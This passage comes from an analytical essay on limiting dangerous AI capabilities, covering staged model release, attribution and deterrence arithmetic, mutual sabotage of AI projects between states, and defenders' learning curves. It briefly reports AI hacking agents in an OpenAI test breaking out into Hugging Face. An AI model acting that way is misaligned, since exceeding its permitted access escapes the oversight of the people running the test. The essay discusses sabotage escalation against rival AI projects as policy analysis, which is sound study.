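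How widely to share an AI system depends on how dangerous it is. A developer can give a fairly harmless security tool to everyone and pay small companies to adopt it. It can offer a model that writes working attacks to vetted security researchers and record how they use it. If a model is as good at hacking as a hostile state's hackers, the developer or a government can keep it in-house and use it to run test attacks on power companies that request them. The companies then learn their weaknesses without getting access to the model.

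Choosing which defenders get early access is hard. Hospitals and schools need the help most, but many have nobody who could use the model or keep it secure. A few large software companies can use it immediately, and each repair they make protects all their customers. But if nearly everyone is refused access, attackers with a free model a few months old may be better equipped than most of the organisations they attack.

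Anthropic's Project Glasswing, the restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview, is the largest test of the idea so far. When the project began in April 2026, Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Over 99% of them were still unrepaired at the time. Later that month, Mozilla said that a single new version of its Firefox browser fixed 271 flaws the model had found.

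Both companies were describing their own work and had reason to present it well. Still, the numbers show that the model found flaws far faster than people fixed them. Someone has to confirm each flaw, write a repair, test it and persuade users to install it. Browsers install repairs automatically within days, but a hospital scanner may never get them. If free models reach Mythos Preview's level six or seven months after April 2026, the programme had until October or November to do all this.

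The counts don't show how far p fell. That depends on how many flaws remain, which nobody knows, and an attacker needs only one that works. Fixing 271 serious flaws makes Firefox much harder to attack if it had 300 that a model like Mythos Preview could find, but hardly any harder if it had 3,000.

Ordinary security work matters as much as finding new flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that, after the Zero Energy results, Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, advised organisations to take systems off the internet if they don't need to be on it, repair flaws within hours instead of days, watch for intruders continuously, and retire old machines that nobody can repair. He also advised them to practise isolating and restoring systems while keeping essential services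 running. Haigh acknowledged that none of this was new, and said the simulated network may have been better protected than many real ones.

Organisations had this advice for years and many did not follow it, so a few more months may not change much unless knowing that an attack is coming prompts them to act. Glasswing showed defenders where the flaws were, but it did much less about the cost of repairing them. Whether organisations learn to harden their systems without first being attacked is a separate problem.

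### Esvelt's plan for pandemics

*Delay, Detect, Defend*, a 2022 paper by the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt, made a similar proposal for biology. Esvelt expected that within a decade tens of thousands of skilled people would be able to start a new pandemic on their own. He was worried mostly about biotechnology in general, not language models, so his case does not depend on a forecast of AI progress.

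To delay attacks, he wanted governments to ban the experiments that identify which viruses could cause a pandemic, to make laboratories liable for catastrophes, and to have suppliers screen all orders for synthetic DNA. To detect them, he proposed routine genetic sequencing of samples, for example from travellers and wastewater, to pick up any sequence growing exponentially, including one nobody had thought to look for. To defend against them, he proposed protective equipment good enough for essential workers to keep food, water and power running, and lamps whose ultraviolet light kills germs in occupied rooms.

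Esvelt and Toner both treat delay as useful only because of what follows it, but the things being delayed differ. AI controls hold back a general ability that several companies are racing to build and that free models reproduce within months. Esvelt wants to hold back a particular fact, which virus would spread, and very few laboratories are trying to find it out. Falling costs don't automatically reveal that fact, so a ban could plausibly last for years. But a published genome, like published model weights, can't be recalled.

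Critics of the ban object that the experiments it would stop could also help scientists prepare vaccines. They are right that the ban would have a downside, but its size depends on whether anyone would develop and test a vaccine against a virus that has never infected people, which has rarely happened.

Biology also needs the longer delay, because hardening there is slow. Replacing the air systems and lighting of millions of buildings takes many years, as does building factories to supply masks for a whole workforce. If p halves only every three years, the seven-month lag of open-weight models prevents 13% of later attacks, while a six-year delay prevents 75%. No current control on AI models looks able to last six years. Screening DNA orders might, because an attacker with perfect instructions would still need the DNA. But it would have to be much stricter than the current voluntary checks,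 under which companies filled 36 of 38 disguised orders.

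## Attribution and deterrence when few could have attacked

The calculations so far assume that limiting the number of capable actors, N, leaves the risk from each, p, unchanged. But p includes the chance that an actor tries at all, and people are less likely to try if they expect to be caught. When fewer people can carry out an attack, investigators have fewer suspects. A control that cuts N may therefore also lower p, and prevent more attacks than one would estimate from R alone.

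### How the number of suspects affects confidence

Suppose that N actors could have carried out an attack and each is equally likely to have done it. Investigators find evidence, such as the style of some malicious code, that fits one suspect 100 times better than it fits any of the others. By Bayes' rule, the chance that this suspect is guilty is

confidence = 100 / (100 + N − 1)

The N − 1 in the denominator counts the other suspects. The evidence fits each of them slightly, and if there are a thousand of them, those weak matches can together outweigh a strong match to one person.

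A rational attacker holds back if the chance of being identified, multiplied by the punishment, is greater than the gain from the attack. The table shows how large the punishment must be to deter an attack, and how strong the evidence must be for investigators to be 95% sure who did it.

| Suspects (illustrative) | Confidence with 100-fold evidence | Punishment needed, as a multiple of the gain | Evidence needed for 95% confidence |
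| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 9% | 11 | 19,000-fold |
| 100 | 50% | 2 | 1,900-fold |
| 10 | 92% | 1.1 | 170-fold |

Cutting the number of suspects tenfold helps investigators about as much as making their evidence ten times stronger.

Suppose the punishment for an attack is five times the attacker's gain. With 1,000 suspects, the expected punishment is less than half the gain, so attacking is worthwhile. With 100 suspects, the expected punishment is two and a half times the gain, more than enough to outweigh it. Now suppose each of the 1,000 actors had a p of 1%, and a control leaves only 100 able to attack. If half of those 100 then decide not to attack, λ falls from 10 to 0.5 instead of 1, so a control with an R of 10 cuts expected attacks twentyfold.

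Deterrence may not rise steadily as the number of suspects falls. A government that retaliates only when it is 90% sure would punish nobody when it is 9% sure, with 1,000 suspects, or 50% sure, with 100. All of the added deterrence would then come from cutting the number of suspects from 100 to 10.

Some controls also improve the evidence about who carried out an attack. Trusted access gives a developer a list of users and logs of what each asked the model to do. Chip export controls provide much less evidence, since there is no public record of who owns a smuggled chip.

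### How one aggressive attacker shelters the others

The formula treats all suspects as equally likely, but investigators suspect some actors more than others, and attackers know it. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models this situation mathematically, with cyberattacks in mind.

The model has one defender and several possible attackers, at most one of whom gets an opportunity to attack. Each possible attacker privately knows how much it would gain from attacking. The defender sees a signal that may be correct, or may lead it to perceive an attack that never happened, miss one that did, or blame the wrong attacker. The defender then chooses whether to retaliate. It benefits from retaliating against the real attacker and is worse off if it retaliates against an innocent party.

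An attacker strikes if its gain exceeds the extra risk of retaliation that striking brings. The word "extra" matters because an innocent party may suffer retaliation anyway, and the more often that happens, the less it gains by staying innocent. The defender retaliates against a suspect if the benefit outweighs the chance that the suspect is innocent. Leaving out false alarms, the chance that attacker i is guilty is

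confidence in i = (a_i × e_i) / (a_1 × e_1 + … + a_n × e_n)

where a is the probability that an attacker uses its opportunity and e is the chance of seeing this signal if it did. If every a is the same and the evidence fits one suspect 100 times better than the rest, this becomes the earlier formula.

The main result, which follows from the a terms, is that when one attacker becomes more aggressive, the others do too. The defender suspects the first attacker more and everyone else less, so the others face less retaliation. In the illustrative case of ten suspects, the defender is 92% sure of the culprit. If one of the other nine became 50 times as likely to attack as anyone else, confidence in the true culprit would fall to 63% on the same evidence. Baliga and colleagues conclude that a country can't deter its rivals one at a time, because neglecting a minor attacker makes attacks by the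 major ones harder to attribute.

How suspect each attacker is depends on how aggressive it is relative to the others, so if all of them doubled their attacks, each would be at least as suspect as before. This keeps attacks from escalating until everyone attacks all the time, and the model therefore has only one equilibrium.

The result also holds in reverse. A leaky control that stops mostly weak actors leaves the strong ones with fewer petty attackers to hide among, so the strong ones may attack less often. The size of this effect can't be estimated from the model, which covers only attackers who weigh gains against retaliation.

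The cases that Baliga and colleagues describe are consistent with the model but don't test it. According to American officials, Russian military intelligence attacked computers at the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics through North Korean internet addresses. North Korea was already a prime suspect for such attacks because of its hack of Sony Pictures. Russia might have attacked even without a plausible suspect to blame, so the case shows only that attackers try to shift suspicion to someone else.

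Better detection and attribution usually strengthen deterrence in the model, for instance when they reduce false alarms or catch more attacks that are easy to attribute. But they can also weaken it. Suppose American analysts discover a snippet of code that only North Korean hackers use. An attack containing it is certainly North Korean, but an apparent attack without it now looks more like a false alarm, so the United States becomes less willing to retaliate when the snippet is absent. In the paper's worked example, the snippet turns up in only a quarter of attacks, which is too few to deter North Korea by itself, and North Korea goes from attacking at a quarter of its opportunities to attacking at a third.

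A developer's logs could have the same effect. If every attack through the developer's service left a clear trace, investigators who found no trace would tend to rule out the registered users. A registered user who also had a stolen copy of the model could then attack with it, with less fear of being caught.

A defender can deter more attacks by committing to a retaliation policy in advance. In another worked example, a defender without a fixed policy retaliates half the time after both strong and weak evidence, and the attacker always attacks. A defender that commits to a policy retaliates three-quarters of the time after strong evidence and never after weak evidence, and the attacker attacks at only a quarter of its opportunities. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2019) apply this to American policy in *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence*, which recommends retaliating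 hard when the origin of an attack is clear and holding back when it isn't. A control that leaves fewer suspects makes the origin of more attacks clear.

### Whether a state could attack through terrorists

A state that wanted to attack without being blamed might give a weapon to someone else. Fear that a government would secretly pass nuclear material to terrorists was a core justification for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, Lieber and Press (2013) agree that a state that could arrange an anonymous nuclear attack could destroy an enemy and escape retaliation. They then examine how likely such an attack is to stay anonymous.

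International Security's brief *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists* reports that, in a decade of data on terrorist attacks, investigators had traced 73% of high-casualty attacks. The rate was 97% for attacks that killed ten or more people in the United States or on the territory of a major ally.

That identifies the terrorists but not the state behind them. To identify the state, Lieber and Press rely on there being few suspects. Few countries sponsor terrorism, few terrorist groups have more than one sponsor, and only one sponsor, Pakistan, has nuclear weapons or enough material to make them. They infer that leaders who understand this will be as reluctant to give terrorists a weapon as to use it themselves.

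A government can retaliate without being certain who was responsible. The Wilson Quarterly's *Who's Afraid of Nuclear Terrorism* describes an argument that if Hezbollah set off a bomb in Israel, uncertainty about Iran's role would probably not stop Israel from retaliating harshly. This willingness to retaliate strengthens deterrence, but it also puts innocent states that look guilty at risk.

Deterrence can work even when attribution is imperfect. For example, if investigators identified the group 73% of the time, and its sponsor in 90% of those cases, they would find the sponsor about 66% of the time. A state that expected to be destroyed if caught would need an enormous gain to accept that risk.

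The argument is strongest for nuclear weapons, but the evidence is mostly indirect. No terrorist group has used a nuclear weapon, so the 97% figure comes from other attacks, after which groups often claim credit. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Study Downplays Threat of “Nuclear Handoff,” But Nuclear Terrorism Threat Remains* (2013) raises another objection in its title. Terrorists could steal a weapon instead of receiving one, and the threat of retaliation against the owner would not deter a thief, although it would give the owner a good reason to guard its stock.

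The same reasoning applies to AI only while few states have the capability. If three governments had a model able to shut down a power grid and a criminal gang used such a model, investigators would have three places to look for the source. Once anyone could download an equally good model, the gang would need no sponsor, and a state that did help could plausibly deny having done so.

### Sabotage between AI powers

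Hendrycks and colleagues propose a different kind of deterrence for the great powers, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one. They expect that a state racing to build a vastly superhuman AI would alarm its rivals, whether or not it kept control of the system, and that the rivals would sabotage the project before it finished. The prospect of sabotage would then deter every state from racing.

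They describe a series of escalating responses. A state could begin by spying on a rival's developers, then secretly corrupt the training of a model. If that failed, it could openly hack the data centre's cooling or power supply, and finally bomb the data centre. They think hiding the machines underground would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and would still leave the project open to hackers and insiders. To keep the standoff stable, they want states to explain in advance what would provoke each response, build large data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody attacks a harmless one.

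Deterrence through mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) depends directly on chip controls, which leak. Hendrycks and colleagues say MAIM works only if destabilising AI stays with rational actors, and they want to stop chip smuggling partly for that reason. A few dozen smuggled chips wouldn't undermine MAIM, and the owner of a destabilising AI project would be fairly easy to identify because only a few states could run one.

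In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list features that made nuclear deterrence stable and argue that AI lacks most of them. Everyone can recognise a nuclear launch, but AI improves gradually, so a state could edge towards a dangerous system without taking a step that clearly justified an attack. Sabotage might fail, since a country can rebuild data centres and move its training elsewhere. The threat of sabotage might also not be credible, because the United States declared in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

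They add that AI could make attacks harder to attribute by imitating another country's coding style, or by acting as a swarm with no clear operator. This objection seems stronger against deterring attacks carried out with AI than against MAIM, because a state can sabotage a rival's data centre without knowing who carried out any earlier attack. But secrecy does limit the threat of sabotage. During the Stuxnet operation, which sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges for more than a year, the Iranians blamed faulty parts, incompetence or domestic saboteurs. Sabotage that the victim mistakes for an accident can slow a project, but it can't deter anyone.

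According to *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the AI war games MIRI describes, sabotage between the United States and China slowed both sides without stopping either. A country would fear a delay to its project much less than the project's destruction, particularly if the prize is world dominance.

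Hendrycks has suggested a clearer trigger for action, thousands of AI systems doing AI research without people. He expects such an effort to take months and to be visible to rivals. MIRI replies that waiting for this leaves almost no margin for error, and would rather draw the line at the factories that make advanced chips or at large concentrations of those chips. These are easier to see, but a government that drew the line there would also have to give up some harmless uses of AI.

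*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends the plan by arguing that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, so it is better to govern those threats with stable rules. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that the threats would work.

Other proposals rely less on threats. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose making the American AI industry more resilient. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint. Both treat resilience as a form of deterrence, since an attacker gains less from a target that can recover.

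### The anthrax letters

The 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five Americans, are a good test of whether a short list of suspects leads quickly to the culprit. The powder was of the Ames strain, which investigators found only about 20 laboratories held. The FBI collected more than 1,000 samples from these laboratories, and geneticists found that eight of them shared four mutations with the powder. All eight came from a single flask overseen by Bruce Ivins, the army scientist whom the FBI eventually blamed.

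The government still took nearly seven years to name Ivins. In 2002 the attorney general publicly called another scientist, Steven Hatfill, a "person of interest". The government later cleared Hatfill and paid him millions of dollars to settle a lawsuit. In August 2008, days after Ivins's suicide, it announced that he was the culprit, and it closed the case in 2010.

There were more suspects than the number of laboratories suggested, because more than 100 people had had access to the flask. The genetic evidence fitted all of them equally well, so investigators needed other evidence, such as Ivins's unexplained late nights in the laboratory, to distinguish him from the rest. Under the illustrative formula, even evidence that fitted him 100 times better than anyone else would have left investigators only about 50% sure that he was the attacker.

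In 2011 the National Research Council found that the science alone could not settle the source, partly because the same mutations might have arisen independently elsewhere. It called the genetic evidence consistent with the flask being the source, but less conclusive than the Justice Department had claimed.

The case is also evidence against assuming that having few possible suspects deters attacks. If the FBI was right, Ivins attacked even though he was one of a small group with access to the strain. He may not have expected geneticists to trace the spores to a flask, since the methods were new. The letters carried Islamist slogans, and the first ones went out a week after the 11 September attacks. Baliga and colleagues find that attackers do best to imitate whoever is already the main suspect, which that week was al-Qaeda.

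### Culprits who are not on the list

Punishment doesn't deter people who accept death, such as some of those in Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual". If half of the expected attacks came from such people, even perfect attribution and severe punishment could at most halve λ. AI agents that attack without anyone telling them to can't be deterred either, although the prospect of liability might make their developers more careful.

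Attackers who do fear punishment can use someone else's access. If they take over a vetted researcher's account, the trail leads to the researcher. In Baliga and colleagues' model, attackers prefer to imitate parties whose attacks are easy to detect and identify, because investigators find evidence against those parties convincing. Trusted access makes its users easy to identify, so it may also make them attractive to impersonate.

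A leaky control guarantees that some capable actors are missing from the list. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the culprit is one of them, and that the evidence can't distinguish listed from unlisted culprits, perhaps because the outsiders use stolen accounts. Confidence in the listed suspect is then

confidence = 0.9 × 100 / (100 + N − 1)

| Listed suspects (illustrative) | Culprit certainly listed | 10% chance that the culprit is unlisted |
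| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 9% | 8% |
| 100 | 50% | 45% |
| 10 | 92% | 83% |
| 1 | 100% | 90% |

Confidence in an attribution can't rise above 90%, however short the list of suspects is or however well the evidence separates them, so a government that required 95% confidence before retaliating would never retaliate.

In 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible action against Iraq, American officials discovered intruders in military computer networks. The attacks appeared to come from Abu Dhabi. As Baliga and colleagues recount, the Defense Department at first blamed Iraq and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, but the intruders turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel, who would not have been on any list of hostile states.

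Evidence that is only about twice as likely if the culprit is on the list as if he isn't would raise the 90% ceiling to 95%. A developer might get such evidence by checking whether a suspect's account logged in from its usual device, or whether the attack used a feature that stolen copies of the model lack.

Shortening the list of registered users doesn't raise the ceiling on confidence in an attribution, and it can lower it. Suppose a service has 100 registered users and 11 outsiders with stolen accounts, all equally likely to attack. Confidence that the registered suspect is the attacker is about 45%. If the developer cuts the register to ten users but leaves the 11 outsiders, the number of capable actors falls from 111 to 21, but more than half of them are now outsiders and confidence falls to 44%. If it also stops ten of the outsiders, confidence rises to 83%.

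## Whether defenders can harden without being attacked often

A control that leaves fewer attackers also gives defenders less practice. Kapoor and Narayanan's warning about the dam that eventually breaks rests partly on this worry, which runs as follows:

1. Defenders improve mainly by experiencing attacks.
2. Controls make attacks rarer.
3. So defenders improve more slowly while a control holds.
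4. Controls on AI eventually fail, because somebody steals the restricted model or publishes one that is just as good.
5. Attackers then face weaker defenders than they would have without the control, and the extra harm may exceed the harm that the control prevented.

Any control that works makes attacks rarer, and free models have so far caught up with restricted ones within months. It is doubtful whether defenders need to be attacked to improve, and whether the harm from losing that practice could outweigh the benefit of a large cut in attacks.

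### A learning curve for defenders

In many industries the cost of making something falls by a fairly steady percentage each time total output doubles. Suppose defenders learn in the same way, so that each doubling of past attempts lowers an attacker's chance of success by 20%. This is an assumption, and there seems to be no measured curve of this kind for cyber or biological attacks. It gives

chance that attempt n succeeds = s × n^(−0.32)

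where s is the chance for the first attempt. The exponent is −0.32 because 2^(−0.32) is 0.8.

The next table uses an illustrative s of 50%. Defenders first face 100 attempts without a control, or 10 with a control that has an R of 10. The control then collapses, and defenders face 100 more attempts in both cases.

| Illustrative figures | No control | R = 10, then collapse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attempts before the collapse | 100 | 10 |
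| Successes before the collapse | 16.3 | 3.2 |
| Chance that the next attempt succeeds | 11% | 23% |
| Successes in the next 100 attempts | 10.0 | 14.3 |
| Total successes | 26.4 | 17.4 |

The control cuts successes about fivefold, not tenfold, and the next attempt is about twice as likely to succeed. The control still reduces total successes, because it prevents about 13 before the collapse and adds about four after it.

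In this model, the collapse can cancel the gain only if something else also goes wrong. Defenders' skill depends only on how many attempts they have seen, so protected defenders are at an earlier point on the same learning curve, and they face fewer attempts in total.

The 90 prevented attempts might all happen later, in addition to the 100. With or without the control, defenders would then face 200 attempts and 26.4 of them would succeed, so the control would only delay the harm.

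Later attacks could also be more damaging than earlier ones. The control prevents 13.2 early successes and adds 4.2 later ones, so it causes as much harm as it prevents if each later success does about 3.1 times as much damage as an early one. That multiple is about 14 if ten attempts follow the collapse and 1.6 if a thousand do.

The attempts could also come too fast for anyone to learn from them. If they all arrive at once, the success rate stays at 23% for the protected defenders and 11% for the others, and a burst of about 112 attempts cancels the gain. If controls cut 1,000 attempts to ten (R = 100), a burst of about 430 cancels it. A gang with a stolen model could start that many runs in a day, so for cyberattacks this is probably the most realistic way for the worry to come true.

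The results depend heavily on the assumption that the success rate falls by 20% with each doubling of attempts. If it halved instead, 100 attempts would produce only 1.8 times as many successes as ten, and the next attempt after ten would be about nine times as likely to succeed as the next attempt after 100.

### What a rare disaster teaches

The curve assumes that defenders never forget, but coal mines' safety gains after fatal accidents faded. *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain* (Madsen, 2009) uses federal records of 20,864 American mines between 1983 and 2006, with 938 fatal incidents. According to BYU, where Madsen taught, a fatal accident made another one at the same mine about 85% less likely for two years. The effect then weakened, and about five years after the accident the mine was as dangerous as before. A minor accident lowered the chance of a fatal one by only 7%, and only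 for a year. A fatal accident at one mine lowered the chance of one at any other American mine by 2.5–3%.

An average mine has a fatal accident about once in 250 years. If the protection that follows an accident fades steadily after the second year, one accident removes about three years' worth of risk, or roughly 1% of the 250-year total. A target attacked this rarely learns almost nothing from its own experience, so a control that makes attacks even rarer does little to reduce its learning.

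Companies can also learn from other companies' disasters. The mines had about 39 fatal incidents a year. If we guess that each one lowered the risk at every mine by 2.5% for a year, and that the effects multiplied, together they would have cut the risk by about 63%. A tenth as many incidents would have cut it by only 9%, leaving each mine about 2.4 times as dangerous. That is close to the doubling in the learning curve, so the worry is more plausible for a whole industry than for a single company.

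Madsen couldn't tell from his data why mines learned or forgot. He pointed out that 37% of mining employees leave their jobs each year. If everyone is equally likely to leave, only about a tenth of the original workforce would remain after five years. He also thought the effect on other mines probably grew stronger three or four years after an accident because regulation had tightened. A regulator can tighten rules without waiting for a disaster. Unlike coal mines, attackers look for new methods when the old ones stop working.

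Other research on rare events offers mostly ideas, not measurements. In *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer*, March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991) describe how organisations with few past events to learn from can study each one in much more detail, or learn from near misses and imagined events as well. They warn that neither method guarantees valid knowledge or better performance.

In *Experiencing the Improbable* (2009), Lampel, Shamsie and Shapira distinguish between using a rare event to estimate how often such events happen and using it to work out what the event means. A single break-in is poor evidence of how many will follow, but it may show which machine nobody was watching. *Learning Through Rare Events*, a case study of a railway museum in Baltimore, supports the second use, since interruptions there exposed weaknesses and strengthened the staff's routines for dealing with later ones.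 But one museum can't show how common this is. *Cognitive Reactions to Rare Events* gives reasons for pessimism. People tend to see a rare event as peculiar, which gives them a reason not to change anything, and to fall back on wishful thinking and what they already believed.

### Attacks that fail

Every attempt counts toward the learning curve, including those that defenders block. But people often draw the wrong lesson from near misses. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA staff and contractors to rate a manager whose project had succeeded, failed or escaped failure by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one. In further experiments, people who knew of a near miss chose riskier options than people who didn't.

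*Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) found the same with storms. According to the press service Newswise, participants who had escaped a flood by chance bought less insurance, and those who had escaped a hurricane were less willing to evacuate. Experts in risk analysis and natural disasters made the same mistake as the public. *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015) found that a near miss without visible harm made people less careful, while one with obvious signs of harm did not.

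The worry that preventing attacks leaves defenders less prepared is slightly weaker if defenders learn nothing from blocked attacks. Suppose the 20% improvement comes with each doubling of past successes instead of past attempts. Cutting attempts tenfold then cuts successes about 5.7-fold, and the next attempt is about 1.75 times as likely to succeed. If blocked attacks make defenders complacent, preventing those attacks could help.

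These experiments asked individuals about imagined events, though, whereas a security team that blocks an intruder has records of what the intruder tried. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) studied U.S. airlines between 1990 and 2007. Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* reports that the airlines did learn from near misses, but only from kinds they already recognised and knew to have caused accidents. In March 2000, a Southwest Airlines flight landed too steeply and fast at Burbank, California, and crashed through the fence at the end of the runway. Similar approaches had worked before on the same short runway, so nobody had treated them as a warning.

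A new kind of AI attack might also go unrecognised until it succeeds. But airlines are still the best counterexample to the claim that defenders improve mainly by suffering harm. The risk on American commercial flights has fallen to 0.003 deaths per 100 million passengers, so crashes are now a minor source of lessons. Airlines can learn without crashes partly because they report and share near misses. Organisations without such a system lose those lessons. In *Near-miss organizational learning in nursing within a tertiary hospital*, most of the nurses interviewed said they never reported near misses to their unit, and some shared them only in a chat app.

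### SARS as practice for COVID-19

The 2003 outbreak of SARS, a disease caused by a close relative of the COVID-19 virus, gave some governments practice that others didn't get. It killed 774 people and reached 29 countries and territories. Ru, Yang and Zou (2020), in *Combating the COVID-19 pandemic*, compared 28 of these places, leaving out mainland China, with 150 that had no SARS cases. Between 20 and 31 January 2020, when most of these 178 places had no COVID-19 cases, people in the places that SARS had reached searched Google for COVID-19 twice as much as people in the places it hadn't. In the ten places where SARS had killed people, they searched five times as much as elsewhere.

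Across 142 countries, Ru and colleagues found that the link between rising COVID-19 cases and the introduction of strict government measures was also stronger in countries with SARS deaths. It was about 115% stronger for school closures and 195% stronger for workplace closures. After 11 March, countries without SARS deaths had on average 59% more cases per person and a 25% higher mortality rate. In the version published in 2021, Ru and colleagues add that people in countries with SARS experience complied better with social distancing.

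Ten places are a small group, and most of them are in East or South-East Asia. They may have had other advantages, such as a habit of wearing masks. Ru and colleagues adjusted for continent and trade with China, and the slower response in countries without SARS experience also appeared outside Asia. But they call their evidence on cases and deaths only suggestive. *The determinants of COVID-19 morbidity and mortality across countries* (Chang, Chang and colleagues, 2022) found that SARS experience was among the five factors, out of 21, that best explained differences in case numbers across 91 countries. The paper describes this result as correlation, not causation.

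*Global ecological analysis of COVID-19 mortality* also found that countries with earlier SARS cases tended to have lower mortality, but countries that scored higher on the Global Health Security Index did not. The index rates how well prepared countries are for epidemics, and in 2019 it ranked the United States first and Britain second. This is the best evidence for the worry, because it suggests that plans on paper are a poor substitute for experience. But *Why were some countries more successful than others in curbing early COVID-19* cites the United States as a country that had dealt with SARS and other epidemics and still did badly at first. The United States had no SARS deaths, though, which fits the finding of Ru and colleagues that deaths leave the deeper impression.

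Even at face value, the SARS evidence supports only part of the worry. The countries that did well had been through one fairly small epidemic 17 years earlier, not frequent ones. This fits the learning curve, in which defenders learn the most from early attempts. In the illustration, the first ten attempts lower the success rate from 50% to 24%, and the next 90 only to 11%. The lesson of SARS also lasted much longer than that of a mine accident, probably because some governments built institutions around it, such as Taiwan's permanent command centre for epidemics.

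### Ukraine after 2015

Ukraine has probably had more practice defending against a skilled cyber attacker than any other country. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers for several hours, and a year later they blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour. In June 2017 the malicious program NotPetya spread through an update to Ukrainian accounting software and wiped computers in many countries, causing damage that the White House estimated at $10 billion. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over all three attacks.

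Most essential services in Ukraine kept running after Russia invaded in February 2022, although many people had expected cyberattacks to cripple the country. In April, Ukraine's cyber response team said it had stopped an attack on an energy company with a new version of the malware used in 2016. This is consistent with Ukraine having learned from the 2016 attack.

Other things had also changed. American military specialists had searched Ukrainian networks for intruders shortly before the invasion, and Microsoft and other foreign companies gave a great deal of help. The government moved important data to servers abroad. Russia also had missiles, which can destroy a power station more reliably than software can. No similar country faced the same offensive without the earlier attacks, so nobody can separate the effect of practice from the effect of help.

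Practice in defending against attacks didn't make Ukraine safe. In December 2023 hackers disabled Kyivstar, its largest mobile phone operator, for days. The attacks Ukraine learned from were also very expensive, and people in other countries paid for much of the damage from NotPetya.

### Attacks that controls leave in place

Some attacks are too destructive to be worth learning from, such as an engineered pandemic that killed ten million people, even if it left health agencies better prepared for the next one. An attack is useful as practice only if it does much less harm than the attacks it prepares people for. But the evidence from the mines suggests that people learn less from small events, since a minor accident lowered the risk of a fatal one by 7% and a fatal accident lowered it by 85%.

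Controls aimed at the most dangerous abilities don't stop most small attacks. Anterola and colleagues assume 50,000 ransomware attempts a year against large companies without AI, and another 5,000 with a capable public model. A control that stops nine-tenths of the extra attempts lowers the total from 55,000 to 50,500. If defenders learn only from that year's attempts, the learning curve implies that this reduction raises the success rate by less than 3%. Lost practice is therefore a minor concern for ordinary cybercrime, where defenders will have plenty of practice whatever happens to AI models.

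The concern that defenders will get too little practice is stronger for attacks that few people can carry out without the restricted model, such as breaking into a well-defended network through several unknown flaws, because a control might remove nearly all the attempts. Practice against ransomware would help somewhat, since a company that can restore its systems from backups can do so no matter who wiped them. It would help much less with noticing an intruder who uses a new method.

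Deliberate biological attacks are rare, so health agencies get their practice from natural outbreaks. Those outbreaks would continue under any control on AI, so such controls would take away almost no practice.

### Practice without attackers

Defenders can also pay people to attack them. In 2016 the US Defense Department offered rewards to outsiders who found flaws in a few of its public websites, and in less than a month they reported 138 genuine ones. Such schemes, known as bug bounties, let defenders find weaknesses without the damage of a real attack.

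*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues) proposes doing this with AI on a much larger scale. Developers would train hacking agents in cyber ranges, which are isolated copies of real networks. Agents can learn from whether each attack works or fails, and the range records every step. Defenders would turn those records into patches and tests. They would also train separate AI systems that can find and repair flaws but not exploit them, and release only those systems. The hacking agents would stay inside audited ranges, with stricter limits on the more capable versions.

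Zhuo and colleagues present this partly as an alternative to access controls, which they expect to fail once capable models are widely available. But keeping the hacking agents in audited ranges is itself an access control, and it could leak in the same ways. The proposal works best if the restricted models stay ahead of the public ones for long enough to find the flaws first, so it complements a delay. They also concede that data on complicated real attacks are scarce, that agents handle specialised security tools badly, and that attackers' new methods may differ from anything in the training. There is also a risk that the practice attack escapes, as in OpenAI's July 2026 test, when agents broke into Hugging Face.

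The learning curve gives a rough idea of how much simulation it would take to replace real attacks. In the illustration, the control removes 90 attempts. If defenders learn a tenth as much from a simulated attempt as from a real one, they need 900 simulated attempts. At $168 each, the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on AISI's simulated network, that comes to about $151,000. This leaves out the cost of building the simulation and fixing the flaws the agents find, which would probably be much larger. It also assumes that the 900 runs differ, because defenders learn from a flaw only the first time an agent exploits it.

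Nobody seems to have compared simulated and real attacks directly, so the value of a tenth is a guess. Evidence on simulated attacks aimed at people is discouraging. Researchers at UC San Diego Health sent fake phishing emails to more than 19,500 employees over eight months. Trained employees fell for them less often than untrained ones, but the difference was under two percentage points. The study measured only how training affected responses to more fake emails, so it may be weak evidence about exercises for security teams.

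Simulated attacks on software should work better, because the flaws they expose can be repaired. The Firefox flaws that Claude Mythos Preview found stay fixed even if every engineer who fixed them leaves, whereas a mine loses what its workers knew when they leave. But hospital staff still have to rehearse running for a week without computers, which repairs can't teach them. AISI's simulated networks had no human defenders, so they gave no one that kind of practice.

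### Budgets and attention

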